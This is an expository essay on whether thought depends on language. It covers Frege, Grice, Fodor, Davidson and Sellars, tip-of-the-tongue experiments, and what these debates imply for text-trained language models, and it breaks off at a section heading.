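# Whether Thought Depends on Language, and What That Means for Language Models

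## What does it mean for thought to come before language?

The central dispute about thought and language, in both philosophy and cognitive science, is whether a creature can think that something is so, for instance that it is raining, without a language to say it in. Preston's *Introduction*, which opens a collection of essays on the subject, traces the idea that thinking is a kind of speech back to Plato, whose Socrates calls thinking a talk that the soul has with itself. A rival tradition treats speech as the outward expression of thoughts that a mind could have without it. The test cases used to be animals, infants, and people who never learned a language or who lost one, all of whom might think without words. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have added the reverse case, because they produce fluent language but may or may not think.

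Suppose a woman is loading books onto a shelf when one of the brackets shifts in the plaster. She pulls her hand away, and about a second later she says, "That's going to fall." Something went on in her before she spoke, and it guided both her hand and her words. She may have thought the shelf would fall and then said so, which is the natural description. Or she may have felt alarm, pictured the books on the floor, or drawn back out of habit, and formed a thought only as she spoke. Even if she did have a thought before speaking, it could have been that the shelf would fall, that the bracket had come loose, or that the books were about to slide. These are different thoughts, and her behaviour fits all of them. Preston reports an argument by the philosopher K. V. Wilkes that questions about what a speaker or thinker meant often have no single right answer.

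### The kind of thought in dispute

A *proposition* is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, as "The shelf will fall" and the German "Das Regal wird herunterfallen" do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, philosophers agree that a proposition determines what has to be the case for it to be true, but they agree on little else about what propositions are. A *propositional thought* is a thought whose content is a proposition. A *propositional attitude*, a term Bertrand Russell introduced around 1918, is a state such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition: the woman believes that the shelf will fall, her landlord fears that it will, and a neighbour hopes that it will.

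Grammar offers a rough test of what counts as a thought. Believing, hoping and judging all take a clause beginning with "that", but a sensation of warmth does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes how Sellars, a twentieth-century American philosopher, similarly distinguished thoughts, which are about something, from sensations, which have a felt quality. Skills aren't thoughts either, because someone can balance on a ladder well or badly, but not truly or falsely.

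Mental images are harder to separate from propositional thoughts, because a picture can also be accurate or inaccurate. But the two differ in the logic they can express. The woman can think that the shelf will not fall if she takes the dictionary off it. A picture of an upright shelf without a dictionary lacks that content because it contains neither the "not" nor the "if". Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the negation of a map is not a map. Theories that all thought consists of images or maps therefore have trouble explaining beliefs of any logical complexity, and many cognitive scientists now suppose that minds use several formats.

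Nearly everyone accepts that creatures without language have feelings, skills and some sort of imagery. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats navigate using a cognitive map, an inner representation of the layout of a place. The proposal met with scorn for decades, but there is now broad agreement that mammals navigate this way. A philosopher who denies that rats have beliefs can accept all of this and still deny that a rat thinks *that* the food is to the left.

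### Four claims of priority

"Thought comes before language" can mean several things. In *Language and Thought*, Davies (1996) says that one thing has priority over another if the second depends on the first but the first does not depend on the second. The meaning of the claim therefore varies with the kind of dependence.

The most modest claim is about a single act of speaking. Before the woman says the shelf will fall, she already thinks it will, and that thought guides her choice of words. Introspection seems to support this, and experiments on the timing of speech can provide evidence for or against it.

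A larger, historical claim is that children think before they talk and that our ancestors had thoughts before anyone had a *public language*, a language that people share and learn from one another, such as English or a sign language. The relevant evidence comes from studies of infants and animals.

Another claim, which Davies calls ontological priority, is that thought is possible without language but language is not possible without thought. The historical claim implies the first half, since anything that has happened is possible. But the first half does not imply the historical claim, because some creature might be able to think without language even if human children only start to think as they start to talk.

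The last kind of priority is in the order of explanation, which Davies calls analytical priority. Thought has this priority if a philosopher can explain what it is for words to have meaning by appealing to beliefs and intentions, and can explain what beliefs and intentions are without appealing to the meanings of words. Evidence about timing does not bear directly on this claim. Davies also distinguishes a claim about knowledge, that one can find out what people think without first interpreting what they say.

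One of these claims can be true while the other is false. A chess player decides to castle before touching the king, but nobody could decide to castle if chess didn't exist. Similarly, the woman may have had her thought a full second before her sentence, but been able to have it only because she speaks a language. Her case supports the claim about single acts of speaking, but it is not evidence for or against the claim about possibility.

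Sellars agreed that thought comes before speech in the sense that meaningful speech expresses inner thoughts, which help to cause it. But he held that our *concept* of a thought derives from our concept of speech, and he told a story to show how it could. In the story, people talk as we do but have no words for anything inner. One of them, Jones, notices that his neighbours act intelligently even when they are silent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone changing a kitchen faucet who reads some of the instructions aloud, announces the next step and then works in silence. Jones proposes that something like speech goes on inside the person during the silence, and he calls it thinking. Later the others learn to report such episodes in themselves directly.

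The claims about possibility and explanation are also separable. Physical objects and surfaces cannot exist without each other, but we explain what a surface is by mentioning the object, not the other way round. Someone could likewise hold that thought and language never occur apart and still explain meaning in terms of thought. Davies makes the general point that even if two things cannot exist or be known without each other, it does not follow that each must be analysed in terms of the other.

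### Three positions

On the *thought-first view*, thought can exist without public language, and language expresses it. The British philosopher Paul Grice tried to explain the meaning of words in terms of what speakers intend. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people think in an innate inner code.

On the *language-first view*, public language explains what thought is, or at least we have to analyze thought by analyzing language. Duke's *Dummett on the Origins of Analytical Philosophy* examines Michael Dummett's claim that the second of these is the fundamental axiom of analytical philosophy. Sellars also belongs here because of his account of where the concept of thought comes from.

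Donald Davidson defended the *interdependence view*, on which thought and public language each require the other and arise together. He opened *Thought and talk* (1975) by calling it evident that speaking depends on thinking, because a person who says "The candle is out" without any beliefs or intentions about what the words mean is not speaking. But he held that thinking also depends on speaking, because only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have beliefs.

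A fourth logical possibility is that thought and language are unrelated. Davies allows that this might be true of a language considered as an abstract object, a set of expressions with a proposition assigned to each, but he finds it implausible for a language that people actually use.

Each of the three has a drawback. In Grice's analysis, a speaker makes a sound intending to produce some effect in a hearer, and intending to do so by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought* (Bar-On 2019) retells Grice's story of a creature that yelps on purpose so that another will think it is in pain. Over several stages, the yelp is replaced by signs with no natural link to pain, which the audience understands by working out what the creature intends. Bar-On objects that the creature needs intentions about another creature's recognition of its intentions before there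 is any language. Thought that complex is already very like language, so its origin is as puzzling as the origin of language itself. Davies adds that many philosophers think Grice's analysis cannot succeed even on its own terms.

Dummett's approach, which explains thought through language, has the opposite problem. It must first explain meaning without mentioning beliefs or intentions, and Davies remarks that this leaves little to appeal to except behaviour. Davidson avoids both problems by refusing to explain either thought or language in terms of the other. But it is then hard to say how a child or a species could go from having neither to having both, and Bar-On thinks this difficulty is too serious to accept.

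### A language that nobody speaks

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that thinking takes place in a *language of thought*, a system of sentence-like inner representations that philosophers also call *mentalese*. The meaning of a mentalese sentence depends on its words and how they are combined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to believe that whales are mammals is to have a mentalese sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box", which is shorthand for the role that beliefs play in reasoning and action. If the box also contains the sentence *Moby Dick is a whale*, a mechanical step can add *Moby Dick is a mammal*.

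One argument for mentalese starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if thoughts are built from reusable parts, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a separate, unstructured state.

Fodor's view still puts thought before language, because mentalese is not a public language. It has no sounds, and on Fodor's account thinkers are born with it. Preston points out that its defenders can therefore still credit infants and animals with thoughts. Thinkers later use English to express what they already have in mentalese. Preston groups Fodor with Plato under the name "lingualism", which is fair as a description of the form thoughts take. But Fodor holds as firmly as Grice that thought does not need English or any other shared language.

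Daniel Dennett, reviewing Fodor's book, doubted that a belief needs an inner sentence. He had heard the designer of one chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped people predict the program's moves, yet nothing stored in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Fodor replied by distinguishing the representations a system works on from the rules by which it works. The program represents positions on the board, but its habit with the queen is built into its operation. Dennett's example fits better with *interpretationism*, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that observers can best make sense of by ascribing them. To learn what the woman thought before she spoke, an interpretationist will look at everything she did and would have done, and need not expect to find a sentence in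 her head.

### Systems that begin with words

A *language model* is a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. Developers train it first to predict text. They split the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

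A well-trained model might give a high probability to "fall" after "The bracket is loose, so the shelf will". An algorithm trains the model by changing its weights slightly to reduce the error in its predictions, and repeats this over a vast body of text, often trillions of words. To write, the model produces a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process with the longer one.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises the list layer by layer, using the other tokens, before it makes a prediction. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model has to connect "it" with "class". After the first stage of training, the model can continue text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on examples of good replies and on people's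 rankings of its answers. Many recent models are also trained on images and rewarded for solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

The fact that a language model was trained to predict tokens does not show that it cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. Millière and Buckner call the mistake of inferring this the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores the model's later training and treats the goal that shaped the model as a full description of what the model does. They describe experiments on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", in which the verb must agree with "keys" and not with the nearer word "cabinet". When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's inner states, the model became worse at agreement. An *internal representation* is a state that carries information about something and that the system uses because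 it carries that information. So models have internal representations of grammar. The experiments do not settle whether models also have internal representations with propositions as their content, or whether they have *grounding*, the connection between words or internal states and the things in the world they are about.

Language models start with text, whereas human infants see, reach, want things and respond to faces for months before their first word, and learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a model receives. These differences raise a problem for all three positions. If language expresses thoughts that already exist, as Grice held, then a model that began with only text either has no thoughts, which means that fluent and appropriate speech is possible without them, or acquired its thoughts from words, which reverses Grice's order. Language-first philosophers, who explain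 thought by the use of public language, have to say why a model's use of it should not count. Davidson claimed that thought and talk arise together, among creatures who share a world and respond to one another, but a model can talk without having developed that way.

The four claims need separate answers for a model, as they do for a person. If researchers found that a model settles the content of its answer well before it produces the words, then thought, or something that plays its role, would come before language in that act of speaking. But the model would still have acquired its ability to represent that content largely from language.

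## Does knowing what you mean but missing the word show that thought comes first?

Nearly everyone has had what seems to be a thought without a word for it. In a *tip-of-the-tongue state*, a person can't recall a word they know but feels that it is about to come. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, describes how one of its authors saw a famous actor across the aisle on a plane. The author could list the actor's films, and even some of the characters, but couldn't recall his name. He stared until the actor nodded at him, and just then he remembered the name, Duvall. According to the chapter, this happens most often with proper names, and it happens in every language researchers have examined.

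The passenger seems to have been thinking about a particular man before he had the man's name. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude from such cases that thought in general does not depend on language. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes know what they want to say but cannot find the words, or notice that what they said is not what they meant.
2. To know what one wants to say is to have a thought with a definite content.
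3. So people can have a thought without having the words for it.
4. If people can have a thought without having the words for it, then thought does not depend on language.
5. So thought does not depend on language.

The psychologist Steven Pinker used this argument in his popular book *The Language Instinct* (1994). Wacewicz, in *Language and Thinking*, lists it as one of four reasons Pinker gives for denying that people think in words. The others are that babies perform advanced mental operations before they talk, that monkeys and apes do so without ever talking, and that people can rotate shapes in their imagination. Pinker concludes that people think in mentalese, the inner code that Fodor proposed, and translate their thoughts into a language such as English or Cherokee when they want to communicate them. Preston explains that, on this theory, someone who can't find a word has had the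 thought in mentalese but has temporarily failed to translate it. *Do We Think in Words?* starts from a broader experience, the conviction that we sometimes have quite sophisticated thoughts we don't know how to put into words, and infers that not all sophisticated thought depends on language.

In the best-known description of this experience, the American psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that a forgotten name leaves "a gap that is intensely active". If someone suggests a wrong name, we reject it at once, and the gap left by one name feels different from the gap left by another. Both observations suggest that we have something definite in mind, since otherwise we would have no basis for rejecting wrong names. But James also wrote that the gap contains "a sort of wraith of the name". If he was right, what we dimly have in mind may be the word itself rather than a thought without a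 word.

### Brown and McNeill's experiment

The psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill ran the first true experiment on the tip-of-the-tongue state in 1966. They had first watched for it in themselves. One of them, trying to remember the street where a relative lived, thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord before looking it up and finding it was Cornish. But in several months of observing themselves and asking friends, they collected fewer than a dozen good cases, so they looked for a way to induce the state.

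In Brown and McNeill's *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, 56 students from Harvard and Radcliffe listened to definitions of 49 rare words, such as *apse*, *nepotism* and *sampan*. Students who felt sure they knew a word and were about to recall it raised a hand. They guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any words that came to mind with a similar sound or meaning. The experimenters then read out the word, and the students marked whether it was the one they had been looking for.

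The definitions produced 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. In 233 of these, the student either recalled the word they were after or recognised it when the experimenters read it out, so the experimenters could check the guesses. The students got the number of syllables right 57 percent of the time. Brown and McNeill give the same figure for first letters, though their breakdown by how each state ended adds up to 117 correct out of 233, or 50 percent. Of the words that students listed as similar in sound, 49 percent began with the right letter, compared with 8 percent of the words they listed as similar in meaning.

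Students also guessed better when they were closer to recalling the word. They guessed the first letter correctly in 42 percent of cases where they recognised the word only on hearing it, and in 56 percent of cases where they recalled it before the experimenters read it out. Brown and McNeill considered the recalled words especially strong evidence, because a student who produces the word unprompted cannot just be agreeing that it sounds right.

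These numbers measure what the students knew about a word, not what they were thinking. The experimenters had already given them the meaning in English. A student who could not recall *sextant* had just heard "a navigational instrument used in measuring angular distances", so she still had other words for the thing. Ball (2025), in *Locating tip-of-the-tongue in lexical retrieval*, notes that experimenters still usually prompt people with definitions, general-knowledge questions or pictures, and that giving people the meaning in this way creates problems for the research. It also creates a problem for the philosophical argument, because the students' experience shows only that someone can have a meaning in mind without a particular word for it, not that they can have it in mind without any words.

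### Where the word goes missing

*Tip-of-the-Tongue States Yield Language Insights* (American Scientist, 2008) describes how psychologists who study speech divide the production of a word into stages. The word *sextant*, for example, was on the tip of the tongue for nine of Brown and McNeill's students. To say it, a speaker begins with a message, a general idea that is not yet in words, in this case of an instrument for measuring the height of the sun at sea. Next the speaker selects a *lemma*, an entry in memory that contains a word's meaning and grammar but not its sound. The lemma for *sextant* marks it as a noun. The speaker then retrieves the sound, which has two syllables and begins with *s*, and finally moves the muscles that produce it.

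In a tip-of-the-tongue state, the speaker has selected the lemma but cannot retrieve the whole sound. She feels that she knows the word because she has already selected it. If she retrieves part of the sound, she may know how the word begins, or think of similar-sounding words such as *secant*, *sextet* and *sexton*, as Brown and McNeill's students did. Researchers disagree about whether the sounds of words can influence which lemma a speaker selects, but both sides agree that the failure occurs in retrieving the sound.

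The psychologists Deborah Burke and Donald MacKay proposed that the links between a word and its sounds grow weak when the speaker rarely uses the word, has not used it recently, or is old. If so, encountering the sounds should strengthen the links and help the speaker recover the word. Lori James and Burke tested this in 2000 by asking people questions whose answers were words such as *abdicate*. When someone could not recall the word, they had the person read ten words aloud and then asked the question again. People recovered more words if the list contained the missing word's syllables, as *abstract* and *indigent* do for *abdicate*, than if the listed words were unrelated. Later experiments found that words sharing the whole first syllable helped, but words sharing only the first sound did not.

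People may know a word's part of speech before they can recall the word itself. In another experiment, participants who could not recall *bandanna* silently read a list that included either *banish* or *banjo*. Both words share its first syllable, but only *banish* helped people recall *bandanna*. *American Scientist* suggests that *banjo*, as another noun, competes with the missing word. This would make sense if the person is already looking for a noun.

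If the staged account is right, the gap is within language, between a word's grammar and its sound, rather than between a finished thought and language. The person trying to recall *bandanna* has already selected a particular English noun. The account also includes a wordless message at an earlier stage, but this is an assumption about where speaking starts, and none of these experiments tests what that message is like. Even if there is such a message, a "general idea" of what to say may not be a thought with definite content.

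The experiments count against the simplest ways of identifying thought with speech. Preston mentions the behaviourist John B. Watson, who in 1919 identified thoughts with the action of language mechanisms. If thinking of a sextant were just silently saying "sextant", nobody could think of one while unable to recall its name. But a philosopher can hold that thought depends on language without holding that it is silent speech. Wacewicz accuses Pinker of attacking a straw man, because hardly anybody believes that all conscious thinking takes place in the thinker's native language.

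### An unreliable feeling

Brown and McNeill asked students to guess the first letter of a missing word only when it was on the tip of their tongue, so they could not tell whether students in that state knew more about the word than other students who couldn't recall it. Koriat and Lieblich made this comparison in 1974 and found that people in the state retrieved more partial information. Whether their guesses were also more accurate depends on how accuracy is counted.

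Suppose people have the answer on the tip of their tongue for 100 questions, guess the first letter for 50 of them, and get 5 right. For another 100 questions they don't have the feeling, and they guess the letter for only 10 and get 1 right. They get the letter right on 5 percent of questions with the feeling and 1 percent without it, so the feeling seems to make them five times as likely to know the letter. But 10 percent of their guesses are right either way, and the feeling just makes them guess more.

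According to *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, most studies had divided the number of correct guesses about a missing word by the number of questions. In *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023) gave college students 80 general-knowledge questions with one-word answers. They divided by the number of guesses instead, and the advantage for people in a tip-of-the-tongue state disappeared. Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion* reports that in one experiment, students in the state offered partial information five times as often as other students, but their guesses about sounds and syllables were no more accurate. Averaged over several experiments, students guessed the first letter correctly about 11 percent of the time in the state and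 8 percent otherwise. Yet they believed their guess was right 58 percent of the time in the state and only 7 percent otherwise.

Brown and McNeill's students may have scored so much higher at guessing first letters partly because Brown and McNeill left out the 127 states in which the student never identified the word. But even if the students had guessed wrong in every one of those, they would have been right about a third of the time overall, still far above 11 percent. The two experiments also used different questions and students, and either difference could matter.

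The feeling does carry some information. According to Scientific American, people later pick the correct answer from a list 55 percent of the time if they had the feeling and 42 percent if they did not. Anne Cleary, senior author of the 2023 experiments, suggests that the question may seem familiar, which produces the feeling and prompts people to search their memory. In that case, the feeling leads people to recall fragments of the word, rather than being caused by those fragments as Brown and McNeill assumed.

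The argument from missing words starts from people's reports that they know what they want to say, and these experiments give us a reason to check such reports against something else. They do not show that people are wrong about what they mean, because the students were judging whether they knew an answer and how it began. We can check a report when someone is given a definition or a quiz question, because it fixes what the person is looking for. But if someone says, "I know exactly what I mean, but I can't put it into words," the feeling is our only evidence.

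Philosophers also disagree about what the feeling is, and *Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences* (Calabi, 2016) compares several accounts. Alvin Goldman holds that the speaker is aware of a definite content and lacks only the sound of the word. The case for thought coming first depends on this claim, but Calabi points out that Goldman offers no argument for it. Eric Lormand thinks the experience consists of a sense of effort and an awareness that the sound is absent. According to David Rosenthal, a person with Mark Twain's real name on the tip of their tongue is conscious of knowing the name but not of what the name is. If Lormand or Rosenthal is right, someone can have the experience without being aware of any wordless content.

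Calabi finds that none of these accounts fits every case of having a word "on the tip of my tongue". Someone trying to name the author of *Huckleberry Finn* may recall that the name begins with T and rhymes with "rain", and conclude that they must know it. Calabi thinks this person dimly perceives the word, and compares this to glimpsing something behind a curtain. Other cases may be beliefs about one's own knowledge, or bodily feelings.

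### Davidson's reply to Pinker

Davidson (1997), in *Seeing through Language*, answered Pinker. He accepted much of Pinker's biology, including the claims that children are born equipped to learn a language and that speech has a specialised place in the brain. But he thought the arguments for mentalese were weak. When we can't find the words for what we want to say, he argued, it is enough to suppose that we sometimes cannot get at words we already know, or that once we have a language we can think of new things to say. We need not also suppose that a wordless message is waiting to be translated.

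The passenger on the plane fits the first half of this reply. He had known the name Duvall for years but couldn't recall it. The second half covers cases where the speaker has no ready-made word to remember. A sailor who can talk about instruments, angles and the sun might think of an instrument that nobody has built, and struggle for a minute to describe it. The thought is new, but he may be able to have it only because he has mastered the words for other things.

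Pinker could object that Davidson has explained why the word is missing, but not what the person has in mind in the meantime. If someone had whispered "Al Pacino" to the passenger, he would have rejected the name, so something must already have settled which man he was trying to name. Davidson can accept this and say that the passenger was thinking about Duvall the whole time. He believed that nobody could have thoughts without having a language, but not that each thought comes with its own words, and he argued for his view on other grounds.

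Missing words show that people can have a thought without having the words for it *at that moment*. It doesn't follow, as the argument assumes, that they could have the thought without *ever having had* a language. Davidson's reply rebuts that inference, but not the more modest claim that a speaker may have a thought before finding the words for it.

Davidson also appeals to simplicity, and so does Hauser, who argues in *Natural language and thought* that we think in public languages. One of Hauser's reasons is Occam's razor, the principle that we should not suppose more things to exist than we need. We already know that people have public languages, so we should look there first for whatever sentence-like medium thinking requires. But a simpler explanation is preferable only if it explains the same facts, and Pinker also wanted to explain how babies and apes think. Occam's razor shows that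 missing words are weak evidence for mentalese, but it does not rule mentalese out.

Pinker also pointed to how easily children learn to talk and how much the grammars of the world's languages have in common. Davidson replied that this shows, at most, that children are born with constraints on grammar, not with the concepts or meanings that a language of thought would need. He also objected to mentalese because he thought of language as something like our eyes and ears, a part of us that puts us in direct contact with the world. If we thought in an inner language, he argued, our spoken language would stand between our thinking and the things we think about.

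According to Preston, under the theory of mentalese, we manipulate mental symbols without being conscious of it. Defenders of the theory therefore cannot treat the feeling of having a thought but no words as a direct observation of mentalese. They can at most argue that mentalese would explain the feeling, and that explanation has to compete with Davidson's.

### From one word to a whole proposition

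The experiments asked people for single words, not whole propositions. Suppose a sailor wants to say that the captain measured the height of the sun with a sextant, but she cannot recall the word "sextant". She can say "with that thing for measuring angles", and her listeners will know what she means. The words she still has make clear which thought she is trying to express. So the case shows that she can do without one word when she has the others.

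She might have forgotten *captain* or *measured* instead and still had the same thought. Someone might argue that she could therefore have had it with no words at all, but this doesn't follow. A committee may be able to meet when any one member is absent, but that doesn't mean it can meet when all of them are.

People who notice that they have said the wrong thing provide better evidence about whole propositions. The woman with the bookshelf might say, "The shelf is broken," and then, "No, I mean the bracket has come loose." She may have already thought that the bracket had come loose and expressed it badly. But she may also have heard her own sentence, realised it was not quite true, and only then worked out what was wrong. She could sincerely make the same correction, including the words "I mean", in either case.

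Slips of the tongue are clearer evidence that people plan what they say, but they show less about whether thought comes before language. A speaker who says "cool tart" when she meant "tool cart" knows immediately that something has gone wrong, so she must have had a plan that her words departed from. But she swapped the first sounds of the two words, so she had probably chosen both already, and her plan was already in English.

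Some of what people struggle to put into words may not be propositional. Wacewicz mentions emotions and spirals, which are hard to define but easy to draw in the air with a finger. A person who can't describe a spiral certainly has something in mind, but it may be an image. Images don't support Pinker's case for mentalese, because mentalese is a theory of thoughts with propositional content. Wacewicz points out that most examples showing that people don't think only in words show equally well that they don't think only in mentalese.

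To show that someone has a whole proposition in mind without words, we would need evidence other than their own report, and a person who could not be thinking it in other words. Some people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, come closer to meeting these conditions than a student who has forgotten the word *sextant*. But they once had a language, so a philosopher could still argue that it made their thoughts possible.

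A creature that never had a language has no words to forget, so it cannot be in a tip-of-the-tongue state, and any evidence that it thinks must be of another kind. *Pinker on the thinker*, a reply to Pinker, argues that the decisive challenge would come from people who have no language and can still think abstractly. Pinker mentions people without language who repair broken locks. The reply objects that they may be using visual imagery, and that spiders also build marvellous things, but nobody concludes that they think in "spiderese". A person could perhaps fix a lock by picturing how its parts fit together. Visual imagery would have a harder time explaining how someone worked out that *if* the spring is not broken, the fault must be in the bolt, because a picture cannot express the logic of that thought.

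## Did Frege's context principle make language prior to thought?

A picture cannot express "if" or "two". The same picture of playing cards shows one pack, four suits and fifty-two cards, and nothing in it determines which number is meant. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), the German mathematician who founded modern logic, tried to say what numbers are. He thought earlier writers had gone wrong by asking what a word such as "two" means by itself. People who ask this look for an object that the word stands for, and when they find none around them, they settle for a mental image. Frege's remedy was the *context principle*, the rule that one should ask for the meaning of a word only in the context of a sentence.

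Michael Dummett thought the language-first view began with Frege's context principle. If we find out what numbers are by studying sentences about them, perhaps we can find out what thoughts are only by studying the sentences that express them. But Frege did not draw that conclusion, and much of what he wrote about thoughts counts against it.

Frege stated the principle in four places in the book, and Cariani (2017) points out in *A Context Principle for the 21st Century* that the wording varies. In one place Frege writes that words have a meaning only in the context of a "proposition" (a translation of the German *Satz*, which Cariani takes to mean a sentence). In another he writes that the meaning of a word "is not to be explained in isolation". The first version seems false, because anyone can say who the name "Michelle Obama" stands for without putting it in a sentence. Cariani therefore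 follows the philosopher Øystein Linnebo in reading the principle as a rule about explanations. On this reading, we can say what a word means on its own, but we cannot explain why it has that meaning without mentioning what sentences mean.

### Defining a number

Frege's own use of the principle begins with the sentences in which we count things. He noticed that such a sentence is about a concept, not about a heap of stuff. The cards are one *pack* but fifty-two *cards*, so the number depends on which concept we apply. Likewise, "There are two books on the shelf" is about the concept *book on the shelf*, and we can express the same thing without using a number word:

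There are an x and a y such that x is a book on the shelf, y is a book on the shelf, x is not y, and every book on the shelf is either x or y.

In modern symbols, with B for "is a book on the shelf":

∃x ∃y (Bx ∧ By ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Bz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

Nobody needs a mental image to understand this. The method also works for numbers that nobody can picture, such as zero, since "Venus has no moons" just means that nothing is a moon of Venus.

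Frege was not satisfied, because this explains "there are two" but not "two" as the name of something, as in "Two is a prime number". So he asked when a sentence of the form "The number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs" is true, and answered that it is true when we can pair off the Fs and the Gs with none left over. A waiter who lays one knife beside each plate knows that there are as many knives as plates without counting either. Pairing lets us explain the sense of a whole sentence about numbers without first saying what a number is.

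Frege complained that the pairing rule still doesn't settle whether the number of plates is Julius Caesar. He finally defined each number as a class, so that two is roughly the class of all concepts that exactly two things fall under. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Frege's theory of classes, which ruined this definition. But some philosophers of mathematics still try to build arithmetic on the pairing rule alone.

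According to Duke, Frege modelled the principle on a reform of the calculus. Mathematicians had puzzled over what *dx* stands for, since it seemed to name a quantity that was infinitely small but not zero. They solved the problem by explaining whole expressions that contain *dx* instead of *dx* alone.

### How words can still build sentences

The context principle seems to conflict with *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of a sentence is determined by the meanings of its words and how they are arranged. Compositionality explains how people understand new sentences. You have probably never seen the sentence "The landlord's aunt keeps two sextants in the piano", but you understand it because you know the words and the grammar. Specialists in meaning take compositionality very seriously. Cariani has seen scores of papers rejected for violating it, but has never seen anyone complain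 about a violation of the context principle.

The context principle, which makes the meaning of words depend on sentences, seems to conflict with the principle that sentences get their meaning from words. Dummett answered that the two principles concern different things. We work out what an unfamiliar sentence means by starting from its words, but we explain what it is for a word to have a meaning by starting from sentences, because a word's role is to help determine what sentences mean. Cariani compares this to football, where a striker's objectives are whatever the striker contributes to the team's objectives. The team wins or loses through what its players do, yet nobody could explain what a striker is for without mentioning a team.

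Cariani thinks almost all modern theories of meaning treat a word's meaning as its contribution to sentences. But he doubts this is all Frege had in mind, because it doesn't explain why people who ignore the principle end up taking mental images as meanings. The rule about explanations accounts for this better, because someone who insists on explaining "two" without mentioning any sentence can offer little except an image or an object, and no visible object fits.

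Davidson later extended the principle by adding that a sentence has a meaning only as part of a whole language. By "context," Frege meant a complete sentence. His principle therefore differs from the idea, which matters for language models, that one can learn what a word means from the words that usually appear near it, though the two are easy to confuse.

### The whole before its parts

An older tradition held that the mind starts with ideas and combines them. On this view, the woman who saw the bracket shift had an idea of the shelf and an idea of falling, and joined them into the thought that the shelf would fall. In *Frege's Technical Concepts*, Brandom describes how Frege reversed this order and held that we get concepts by taking judgements apart. Frege still held this view in 1919. In a note reprinted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he wrote, "I come by the parts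 of a thought by analysing the thought."

One reason to agree with him is that a collection of ideas is not yet a thought. The idea of a shelf and the idea of falling are not true or false, either separately or as a pair. Adding a third idea, of something joining the other two, only makes the collection longer. Frege proposed that at least one part of any thought is incomplete, like the expression "( ) will fall", which has a gap where a name should go. We get such a part by removing something from the whole thought.

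Frege also observed that we can often divide the same thought in more than one way. The thought that John loves Mary shares something with the thought that Peter loves Mary, namely that someone loves Mary, and something else with the thought that John loves Anne. We could still have built the thought from ready-made parts, even if we might then expect one of these divisions to be the real one. Someone could assemble it from three small parts, for John, loving and Mary, and notice the larger patterns afterwards. Fodor's theory of mentalese, in which thinkers build thoughts from reusable symbols, can therefore allow for different divisions of the same thought.

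Even if Frege was right, he had shown only that whole propositions come before their parts, not that sentences come before thoughts. In his remark about analysing thoughts, Frege puts a thought before its parts, and the same order could hold for a creature with no language if it could grasp a whole proposition. A philosopher can also make thought depend on language but start with words rather than whole sentences, as Thomas Hobbes did in the seventeenth century when he described reasoning as adding and subtracting names.

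### Thoughts that nobody has thought

Frege used "thought" to mean a proposition, not something that happens in a person's mind. In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), Frege (1918) distinguished three things a person can do with a thought. *Thinking* is grasping a thought, *judging* is accepting that it is true, and *asserting* is making the judgement known. Someone who asks whether the shelf will fall has grasped the thought that it will, but has not judged it to be true.

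Frege argued that thoughts, in this sense, cannot be private. If the theorem of Pythagoras were an idea in someone's mind, each person would have a different one, and we ought to talk about "my Pythagorean theorem" and "his Pythagorean theorem". Two mathematicians could not disagree about it, just as two people can't disagree about whether a banknote is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. Since mathematicians do share theorems, Frege concluded that thoughts belong neither to the physical world nor to anyone's mind, but to a "third realm" of things that we can't perceive with the senses and that exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. He held that the theorem was true before anyone discovered it, as a planet exists before anyone sees it.

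The argument gives good reason to think that different people can grasp the same proposition, but it is less clear that propositions must therefore exist in a realm of their own. Two people can have the same height, yet few would infer that heights exist apart from the things that have them. Dummett, who greatly admired Frege, called this third realm mythology.

Frege went on to say that a thought dresses itself in the garment of a sentence and so becomes *fassbarer*, or "more graspable", to us. The German comparative leaves open whether we could grasp a thought less easily without the sentence. The English translation that Preston quotes has "comprehensible" instead, and Preston takes Frege to mean that the mind cannot grasp a thought until language has clothed it.

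The same essay is evidence that Frege did not identify a thought with any particular wording. He holds that a German speaker can call a horse *Pferd*, *Ross*, *Gaul* or *Mähre* without changing the thought, though the words range from neutral to poetic to disparaging. He says the same about putting a sentence in the active or the passive.

### Why humans need sentences

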